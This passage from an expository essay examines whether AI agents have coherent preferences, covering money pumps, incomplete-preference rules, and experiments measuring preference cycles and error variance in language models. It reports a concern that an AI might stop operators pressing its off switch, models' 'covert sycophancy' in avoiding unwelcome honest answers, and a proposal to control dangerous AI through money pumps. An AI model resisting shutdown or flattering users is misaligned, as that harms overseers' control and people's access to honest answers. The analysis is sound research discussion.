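No robot with fixed weights can carry out this bet. Once it has seen the cake, it compares three numbers: 30w for giving Alice everything, 20 for splitting the cake, and 30(1 − w) for giving Bob everything. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Alice if w is above 2/3, gives it all to Bob if w is below 1/3, and splits it if w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Critch and Russell show that using the colour to break ties doesn't help either, because Alice or Bob always expects less than 27.

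Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what the machine has to do instead. When it estimates how well an action would serve a party, it uses that party's own beliefs. It also changes the weights as it learns more:

current weight of a party ∝ original weight × probability the party gave to what the machine has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 for splitting, so the robot honors the bet and gives her the whole cake. If the robot divides a series of cakes, and neither Alice nor Bob changes their mind about the odds, two red cakes make the ratio 81 to 1 and three make it 729 to 1, so influence shifts to whoever predicts best. Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar found this result somewhat cruel.

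Alice and Bob each expect to gain from the bet, but someone who thought red and green equally likely would expect each of them to get 15 from it, less than the 20 they would get by sharing. The policy is Pareto optimal because each party judges it by beliefs the other rejects, and they can't both be right. If the aim is to make Alice and Bob as well off as possible, it would be better to resolve their disagreement first. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have already learned what the other believes and still disagree, and suggest that future work should help the parties share information.

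A machine with shifting weights can still be a single agent in a technical sense. From the start, it behaves as if it were uncertain whether it lives in a world where only Alice matters or one where only Bob does, and as if each observation were evidence about which. But anyone inferring its values from how it divides cakes would conclude that it favours Alice when the cakes are red and Bob when they are green.

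How much this matters depends on the agent. In Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar's toy model, the parts of a person share the same beliefs about the world, so Harsanyi's fixed weights are enough. At Wells Fargo, investigators and directors had very different beliefs about how many people the bank had dismissed, so a contract between them could have turned into a bet.

### Never take worse than you turned down

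Thornley came to the opposite conclusion from Wentworth and Lorell. In 2023 he examined the theorems that writers on AI cite for the coherence argument, and argued that none of them proves the claim it rests on. Most are not about losses. The complete class theorem shows that certain agents avoid dominated strategies only if they maximise expected utility, but it assumes that their preferences are complete. Showing that agents with incomplete preferences are open to losses would therefore require a money pump.

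The simplest pump against incomplete preferences, the single-souring pump, comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. It leaves the agent with a slightly worse version of what it started with. Suppose a collector has the egg and a dollar. She prefers this to the egg alone, but can't rank either against the album.

1. A dealer offers to swap the egg and the dollar for the album. She has no preference, so she may accept.
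2. He then offers to swap the album for the egg without the dollar. Again she has no preference and may accept.

If she accepts both offers, she loses a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to accept, as they do in the pump for cycles. This pump can work only on an agent that sometimes swaps between unranked options. Wentworth's chooser never does, so it would keep the egg and the dollar.

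Thornley proposes that such an agent follow a simple policy of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The collector may accept the album, but she will then refuse the egg alone because she has already turned down the egg with a dollar.

He argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. It would have taken A if it considered both B and C worse, so at least one of them is not worse than A. Now suppose that B is worse than A, so the policy forbids it. Then C is not worse than A. The agent can't prefer B to C, because by transitivity it would then also prefer A to C.

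This makes the policy much easier to keep than the pizza customer's plan, which required her to refuse a slice she strictly preferred. The collector only has to remember what she turned down. An agent that doesn't know what offers are coming can still lose something, but Thornley, like Gustafsson, doesn't count that against its preferences.

### A choice between plans

Soares objected to the veto committee because an agent can avoid losses and still miss gains. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) tries to prove that an agent can be invulnerable, meaning that it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, without completing its preferences. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans instead of single options. It may pick any available plan unless that plan is worse than another available one or was worse than another at an earlier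 stage.

Petersen proves that agents following this rule are invulnerable under several assumptions about how they plan, including backward induction when outcomes are uncertain. The proofs require only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

Suppose the man with two invitations follows this rule, preferring a plan if both of his parts expect to gain from it. He will reject a plan to always stay at home, because both parts expect more from accepting whichever invitation comes. If the job comes up, he can accept it without acting against any preference, because he never ranked the job against staying at home. He gets the gain that Soares pointed to, and his parts need no contract. They needed one before only because each could veto an invitation after it arrived.

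Petersen also asks whether such an agent will gradually start to act as if its preferences were complete. He calls this trammelling and defines it as a shrinking of the set of options the agent may choose from. He argues that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent can foresee all its possible choices, since the plans it was free to choose at the start don't change. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it prefers water to hay.

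If new options appear that the agent never thought of, some trammelling is possible, but Petersen proves that it is limited. Suppose the agent can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums, but never an egg with an album. However many choices it has made, it remains free to choose either the best egg or the best album it has encountered. Petersen left some cases for later, including the combination of unforeseen options and chance events, and his argument about foreseen choices is conceptual rather than a theorem.

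In the comments under Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this defines the problem away. If the agent picks a plan at the start and then follows it, it will behave as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the trammelling still happens, but all at once. He was concerned about Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. If the AI happens to choose a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, it might stop its operators from pressing the switch. Petersen agreed that his rule alone wouldn't prevent this, but replied that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. He also pointed out that an agent that picks the album today might pick the egg if offered the same choice again, so one choice doesn't reveal a preference.

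The weekend example suggests that both are partly right. Suppose the man knows that he will face the same two possible invitations on two weekends. He might plan to accept only the job on the first weekend and only the gathering on the second. Each half of this plan is acceptable alone, but the whole plan gives each part of him an expected gain of only 1 (1.5 − 0.5). Each part could expect 2 if he accepted whatever came on both weekends, so Petersen's rule forbids the mixed plan. To avoid missing a gain for both parts, the man has to weigh the parts consistently across all the choices he foresees, as Harsanyi's theorem implies. Those choices will then fit a single utility function, as Wentworth says, even though he was free to choose among many such functions at the start.

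If he doesn't know about the second weekend in advance, he has more freedom. After planning to accept only the job on the first weekend, he can still plan to accept only the gathering on the second, because the plan that would have given each part of him 2 is no longer available. So how closely an agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser may depend on how far ahead it plans.

### Whose gain is it?

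Wentworth thought that if the parts of an agent would trade with each other, an agent with the same incomplete preferences but no actual parts would commit itself to the same choices. He admitted that he had never worked through the mathematics. Petersen asked for an example in which the agent as a whole, not just its negotiating parts, strictly prefers the commitment to simply following Petersen's rule. He argued that his theorem rules out such an example, because an agent that follows the rule never misses a plan that is better by its own standards.

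Another commenter replied that the agent doesn't need literal parts. It can notice that its preferences behave like a committee's and trade one way of completing its preferences against another to gain more resources. On this view, the only reason Petersen's agent can't be made better off is that it is already making these trades.

The reply is convincing about choices in which every way of completing the preferences favours the same plan. The whole agent then prefers that plan too, and Petersen's rule selects it. But the reply doesn't give the agent a reason to rank the egg against the album permanently. A committee member might want such a ranking if it expected the result to match its own preferences, but the collector as a whole has no preference about which item ranks higher.

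Thornley accepts that developers who build the most powerful agent they can, but understand it poorly, may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser. He denies only that the threat of money pumps would later turn an agent with incomplete preferences into one. If he is right, whether an AI system has complete preferences depends mainly on how its developers trained it.

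## Language models asked to choose

To find out what kind of preferences training has produced, researchers can give a language model the sort of choices Tversky gave his students. They describe two options, ask which the model prefers, and repeat this for many pairs. The model doesn't tire or remember its earlier answers, so they can ask thousands of times. In these experiments, "preference" means only a disposition to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.

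Mantas Mazeika and colleagues used this method in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They described pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked language models which they preferred. They then fitted scores to the answers using a statistical model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. The statistical model assumes that every outcome has a fixed score, that chance shifts the scores a little in each comparison, and that the language model picks whichever outcome then scores higher. If the statistical model fits the answers well, the scores serve as a utility function.

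*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that more capable models had stronger preferences, measured by how far their choice rates were from 50%, and that their choices among three outcomes formed cycles less often. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) says that the preferences found by this kind of research often include some that developers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. This is worrying if a consistent, unintended set of preferences is a sign that the model has goals of its own. But the models had only said what they preferred, and their answers had no consequences.

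### Models that had to do what they chose

Wang and colleagues made each model carry out the task it picked, so that its choices had a consequence. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, named the one it would rather answer, and then answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 were real ones from the website Quora. The other 20 were designed to elicit the kind of text that models write when they are free to write anything. Each model made 900 choices. In another experiment, each model chose between professional tasks from 44 occupations and began work on the one it picked.

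The models largely agreed on which questions they preferred. Nearly all favoured the 20 based on models' own free writing, followed by requests to explain a concept. They avoided ethical judgments, product recommendations and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call avoiding this last group covert sycophancy. Developers commonly train models to be helpful and honest, so this sycophancy may illustrate the gap Kokotajlo describes between a system's explicit principles and the goals that best predict its behaviour.

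On the Quora questions, more capable models again had fewer cycles. The correlation between capability and cycle frequency was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.51.

Part of the trend arises simply because some models tend to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. On the professional tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks were 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues put the options in random order, so a model that always took the first one would in effect choose at random from each pair. A quarter of its trios would then form cycles, since two of the eight equally likely results for a trio are circular.

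They therefore repeated the analysis without the most biased models. For the questions, the correlation across the remaining 14 models was −0.60. Based only on the models' rank order, it was −0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. For the professional tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, too weak to establish a trend.

Wang and colleagues consider the full results more representative, because choosing in a circle is incoherent whatever the cause. This is reasonable if we want to predict the model's behavior. But a model that always takes the first option is choosing consistently by position and has no preferences between tasks. Some of the decline in cycles may therefore show only that more capable models consider both options.

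Reasoning before answering may also explain some of the trend. On the study's questions, models that could reason first had less than half the position bias of those that couldn't. But the six most capable models could all reason first and the six least capable could not, so the effect of reasoning is hard to separate from that of general capability. Anthropic has published similar findings for another model, Claude Mythos, but they cover only five features of a task, such as its difficulty and urgency.

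### One noisy ranking or several

A model's choices can contain few cycles and still not come from a single set of scores. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven models with public weights for this. The models decided which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. Each model judged every pair several times, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

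If each item has a fixed score and the noise is the same for all of them, the choice rates must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. That is, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues tested this in four steps:

1. They ranked the items by how often each won on average.
2. For every three items in that order, they measured how far the first item's rate of winning against the third fell short of what the condition requires, and averaged these shortfalls.
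3. They fitted a curve to the data in which one item's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their average win rates and never falls as this difference grows. From this curve, they simulated 1,000 data sets.
4. They compared the real shortfall with the simulated ones, which differ from the curve only by chance.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was larger than chance would explain. This remained true with the wording and order held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

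Among the failures, the average shortfall beyond what chance would produce ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. With so many comparisons, even a tiny shortfall counts as statistically significant.

Chawla and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices. Their test assumes that the noise is equally large for every item. Suppose a model is sure that Chicago is larger than Boston but has only a vague idea of how large Denver is. It might choose Chicago over Boston 99% of the time, Boston over Denver 52% of the time, and Chicago over Denver 71% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, since 71% is less than 99%, even though the model has a single ranking, with Denver last.

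Their own explanation is that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and draws on a different one from answer to answer. The cycles then arise as they did with Condorcet's voters. They find this plausible because models learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many raters. In their mixture model, a language model answers as follows:

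1. It picks one of its rankings at random, choosing ranking k with probability πₖ.
2. With probability αₖ, it ignores the ranking and tosses a coin.
3. Otherwise, it chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the scores rₖ that belong to that ranking.

The probability of choosing A over B is therefore the sum, over all the rankings, of

πₖ × [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(rₖ(A) − rₖ(B)))]

Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five rankings. They then calculated an effective number, which gives less weight to rankings that the model seldom uses:

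effective number = 1 / (π₁^π₁ × π₂^π₂ × …)

If one ranking has all the weight, this is 1. Two equally common rankings give 2. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6, which is what they found when they fitted the mixture to human answers to the car dilemmas. The effective numbers for the models were:

| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
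| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

An asterisk marks an estimate that is less reliable because the fitting procedure didn't converge properly. Values close to 5 are also doubtful because, when Chawla and colleagues applied the method to artificial data, it recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

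The human answers come from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on what self-driving cars should do in an unavoidable crash. The most common human ranking spares children and pregnant women rather than executives and criminals, while the second most common spares law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors. Gemma 4 31B has a single ranking, which resembles the most common human one. But the human rankings come from many people, so they show that people disagree with each other. We can't tell from them how many rankings one person has, which would be the right comparison for a single model.

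A ranking also doesn't necessarily represent a system of values. One of Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings spares pregnant women but sacrifices children in strollers, which is hard to recognise as anyone's moral outlook. City populations are a matter of fact, so different rankings of them can't reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts Denver, the 19th largest US city, 3rd in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it looks much like uncertainty about Denver's population. They concede that their method can't distinguish multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across items.

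When Chawla and colleagues withheld a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture of rankings usually predicted the missing choices at least as accurately as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements on the car dilemmas and half-lives. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, even though the choices had failed the test for a single ranking. Something other than a mixture of rankings must explain those failures.

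### How cycles can be rare when one scale fits badly

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios. One portfolio might offer an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of risk) of 10%, and the other a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. Each had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

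Their test of transitivity used sets of three portfolios. Whenever a model preferred A to B and B to C, they checked whether it also preferred A to C. Eleven of the twelve models did so in 95.7% to 100% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 85.7%. Choosing at random would have given 50%. All twelve were also risk-averse, though to very different degrees.

Gemma 4 31B was in both this study and the previous one. Its choices between portfolios were transitive 96.8% of the time, yet it failed the test for a single scale on all four of Chawla and colleagues' tasks. Weighing two numbers is presumably easier than judging jokes, but the tests also differ. Buchanan and Foster checked which option the model favoured in each pair, while Chawla and colleagues also considered how strongly it favoured that option, so choices without cycles can still fail to fit a single scale.

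In another test, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in both return and risk. Adding it should not have changed how the model chose between the original two. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122 out of 1, the score a model would get if the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two about 15-fold. Even the best model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.920, equivalent to a change of about 17%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking stays fairly stable but the strength of its preferences does not.

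The position of an option also affected the models' choices. When both portfolios were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite almost always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders to cancel out this bias before testing transitivity. They consider the bias economically harmless because the model gets the same portfolio either way. But a seller who sets the order of the options or adds a decoy might still sway a nearly indifferent model. This supports Bales's point that there are easier ways to take an AI's money than a money pump.

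### Trade-offs between moral values

Cycles were much more common in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), where models had to say which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. One might be a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and the other a US ambassador joking in Britain about the stupidity of Americans.

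Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, using six sets of situations that ranged from more to less serious. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, which gave them 60 sets of choices. They read off the probability that each model assigned to answering "1" or "2" instead of asking repeatedly. This required switching off any reasoning before the answer.

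In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking, meaning that it gave the higher-ranked option a probability of at least 50% in every pair. Only 8 sets still fitted when the required probability was raised to 90%, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2. Some mixture of rankings could produce the model's probabilities in only 13 of the 60 sets.

This counts against several rankings as a general explanation of inconsistent choices. Wasson and colleagues allowed any mixture of rankings, which includes everything that Chawla and colleagues' model can produce, even its coin tosses. But their test is very strict because they read the probabilities directly and so made no allowance for chance. If a model chooses A over B and B over C with a probability of 99.9% each, it must choose A over C with a probability of at least 99.8% to pass. At 99% it fails, although for practical purposes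 it has one clear ranking. The number of failures therefore doesn't measure how far the choices were from a mixture.

More troubling, reversing the order of the options changed the model's ranking of the principles or which trios of choices formed cycles in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of situations, Grok treated physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least serious in the other. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that people's moral judgments also depend on order, and they don't claim that models are more sensitive to it.

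Averaging each model's twelve sets removed most of this. Four of the five models then fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least serious. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the twelve sets.

Averaging over the order of options can hide cycles in a model's choices. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A when it sees the options in one order, and makes the opposite choices in the other. The average is 50% for every pair, so the model looks indifferent and no cycle remains. Chawla and colleagues also combined different wordings and orders when they estimated the number of rankings, so some of the rankings they found may be specific to particular wordings or orders.

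### Do the preferences guide what a model does?

A utility function that predicts a model's choices may not predict its other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first asked each model to choose between outcomes of the same type, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility function to the answers. On average, this function predicted 94.4% of the choices they had left out of the fitting. This result is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' findings because it concerns which option the model picks, not how reliably it picks it.

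They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. In the prompt, they described the task as a competition and said that a sponsor had promised to fund a certain outcome if the entry won. For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked highly and one for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

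The entries written for the preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear improvement. The models could write better entries when prompted differently, and the judges could detect the improvement. Entries won 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed how important it was to do well, and 61.2% of the time when it called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled".

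The models may not have believed in the sponsor. But they didn't ignore the promised outcomes altogether, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won 40.5% of the time against entries for which the prompt promised nothing. Zhou and Ackerman had chosen the harmful outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them.

People don't always work harder for outcomes they prefer, either. Someone who would rather give to one charity than another might write an equally good appeal for both. The models' preferences may therefore still be real, but the experiment does show that consistent choices are weak evidence of a goal the model will work hard to achieve. If "what the model wants" means the outcomes with the highest utility, these models didn't work harder for what they wanted, even when the prompt seemed to give them the chance.

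Models' preferences may influence some behaviours more than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Wang and colleagues report that Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared the preferences models state with those their choices reveal and, according to Wang and colleagues, found only moderate internal coherence. A model's description of its own values is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does.

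### Does predicting the next word rule out consistency?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also helped supervise Wang and colleagues' study, argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models can't be fully consistent because of how they work. A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far, and then outputs either the most probable word or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. An agent instead chooses the action that best serves its desires, given its beliefs. Goldstein argues that no set of word probabilities can make a language model's procedure imitate an agent's perfectly.

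He assumes that an ideally rational model's word probabilities would depend on what sentences mean, so "yes" to "Is A true?" would be exactly as probable as "no" to "Is A not true?". He also assumes that the model would be uncertain about some claims, including claims about which actions are preferable.

Suppose that A and B can't both be true and that the model gives each a probability of 40%, so "A or B" has a probability of 80%. If the model always gives the more probable answer, its answers will be that A is false, B is false, and "A or B" is true. These answers contradict each other even though the probabilities are consistent. The court that averaged its judges' degrees of confidence had the same problem when it accepted whatever was more likely than not.

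Something similar can happen with choices. Suppose a model considers the rankings of Condorcet's three voters equally likely to be correct. If it gives the more probable answer about each pair, its choices will form a circle, as the majority's did. An agent that weighed the three rankings together would be indifferent, since each option comes first in one, second in another and last in the third.

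This example shows only that cycles can occur. Goldstein claims they are guaranteed to occur somewhere, and that money pumps can exploit them. He suggests that people might control dangerous AI by using money pumps to take away its resources.

The experiments can't refute the claim that every model has a cycle somewhere. Four of Buchanan and Foster's models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B) showed no cycles between portfolios, but they may have some elsewhere, as the moral trade-offs suggest. The results are less encouraging for his proposal to control AI, which requires cycles that people can find and that matter to the system. If cycles become rarer as models become more capable, the proposal will be hardest to carry out with the most dangerous systems.

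Buchanan and Foster also provide some evidence against the argument itself. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a preset level of risk aversion, and its probabilities of answering "A" or "B" then closely matched the target. So word probabilities can follow expected utility, at least in a narrow set of choices. If the fine-tuned model always outputs the most probable word, it picks the portfolio with the higher expected utility.

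Goldstein could reply that such a model violates his first assumption. He accepts that his result is conditional, and that a model with consistent choices would need word probabilities that don't follow the meaning of sentences in the way he describes, perhaps making the model significantly less accurate. But a rational model may not have to satisfy this assumption when it is choosing. If a prompt asks for a portfolio, the answer "A" is an action, and its probability need not express how confident the model is that A is better. Developers could train a model to answer factual questions according to its confidence and to make choices according to expected utility.

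Goldstein also considers the reply that his results apply to a model across separate conversations but perhaps not within one. In a single conversation, the model can keep to its earlier answers, much as Pettit's political party could let its past votes settle new questions. We might then regard each conversation as an agent that exists only until the conversation ends. The experiments on cycles put each comparison in a separate prompt, so they measure the underlying model's consistency and could underestimate the consistency of an assistant that remembers its earlier choices.

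## Whether smarter systems are less consistent: the "hot mess" studies

Wang and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in more capable language models. Three years earlier, in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had suggested that coherence in a looser sense falls as intelligence rises. Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals and constantly sabotage themselves. Many warnings about AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal relentlessly. If AI turns out to be more like us, its failures may look more like industrial accidents than the execution of a hostile plan.

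### The 2023 survey

Neither intelligence nor coherence has an agreed measure, so Sohl-Dickstein collected opinions. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all with a doctorate or working towards one in a field such as neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

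Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that one group of raters considered more intelligent tended to be the ones the other group considered less coherent. Comparisons between categories are harder to interpret. The raters considered models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence, but they may not have known how to compare a species with a company. At least one rater judged every organisation more intelligent than any individual person because organisations are made of people.

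The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The disagreement is not surprising, because the coherence question combined three questions: how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as maximising a single fixed utility function, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The first two are about the entity's preferences and whether they stay the same, while the third is mostly about whether its parts work against each other. A thermostat, for example, does very well on the first question because it does only one thing.

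Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot experiment and conceded several limits. The raters were few and had similar backgrounds, and they may have mistaken actions they didn't understand for incoherent ones. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because it is smarter and we understand less of what it does. The trend might also reverse if a system became smart enough to make itself more coherent.

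The choice of entities could also have produced a negative relationship. Suppose a model becomes well known if it is either very capable or unusually single-minded. A list of well-known models will then leave out most of those that are neither, so the capable models on the list will tend to be less single-minded than the others, even if the two qualities are unrelated among models in general. The survey is therefore better evidence of how scientists use the word "coherent" than of how minds work.

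### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and worked with others on a measure that didn't depend on opinion. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same task at least 30 times and divided their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

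error-incoherence = variance / error

Error-incoherence ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where the model is right on average and all its error comes from variation between its answers.

A model can improve in both respects and still have higher error-incoherence:

| | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
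| Larger model | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The larger model has three quarters less error. But its bias fell faster than its variance, so variance makes up a larger share of the error that remains.

The measure is easiest to understand for programming tasks, where an attempt either passes a test (1) or fails it (0), and the right result is always 1. If a model passes a test in a share p of its attempts, then

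bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)
error = 1 − p

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence on a single test is the pass rate. For a set of tests, it is roughly the chance that a failed attempt would succeed if the model tried again. Error-incoherence must therefore rise when a model starts to occasionally pass a test it used to always fail.

### Longer attempts scatter more

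The main experiments, from the summer of 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Developers have since released much more capable models. There were three kinds of task:

- multiple-choice questions, from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge)
- 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which come with tests that a correct solution should pass
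- questions about safety, such as whether the model would object to being disconnected.

For the multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues split the error using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They found similar patterns with other methods.

Hägele and colleagues report that, for all their tasks, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on software problems where they took more actions. For the multiple-choice safety questions, though, they plotted only the sets with a noticeable trend. When they asked Sonnet 4 one of the questions about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. This example isn't typical, because they chose it for its variance, which was among the highest. But a model that answers this way hasn't shown a stable wish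 to keep running.

Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so longer reasoning might only reflect difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the attempts at each question by its median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. This comparison answers a commenter who thought the result was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks.

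Setting a larger reasoning budget, which lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget probably helps models backtrack and correct errors, but companies don't publish how these budgets work. When a model spontaneously reasons for a long time, the long reasoning could be a symptom of confusion as well as a cause.

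The study did not test why longer attempts scatter more. One explanation in the paper is that random deviations accumulate unless something corrects them. This explanation is incomplete. If each of n steps adds an independent random deviation with variance v and a constant deviation b, the total variance is nv and the squared bias is n²b². The squared bias grows faster, so error-incoherence would fall as attempts get longer. For it to rise, either deviations have to compound, as when an early slip changes the course of the rest of the attempt, or the constant deviation has to be very small.

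Averaging several attempts reduces the scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the table above, averaging 32 attempts would reduce the variance from 0.02 to about 0.0006 and error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.06. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

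### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose as size increased, with a lot of noise. Two older families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, showed broadly the same pattern, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence didn't rise on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than size did.

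Part of this pattern may come from the measure itself. If small models consistently choose the same wrong answer to a hard question, a larger model that is sometimes right will usually have higher error-incoherence. On easy questions, the few errors large models still make may be ones that retrying can't fix, including cases where the answer key is wrong. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no mistakes, but benchmarks often do. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that an OpenAI audit found tasks in that benchmark whose tests reject correct solutions. A model that solves such a task correctly every time appears to have a consistent bias.

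### Models trained to imitate an optimiser

An AI system could fail by pursuing the wrong goal effectively or the right goal badly. To find out whether models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it well, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that looks for the lowest point of a function.

1. They chose a bowl-shaped function of four variables that curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, which makes it awkward to descend.
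2. They had an ordinary optimiser walk towards the bottom from 20,000 random starting points, always taking steps of the same length.
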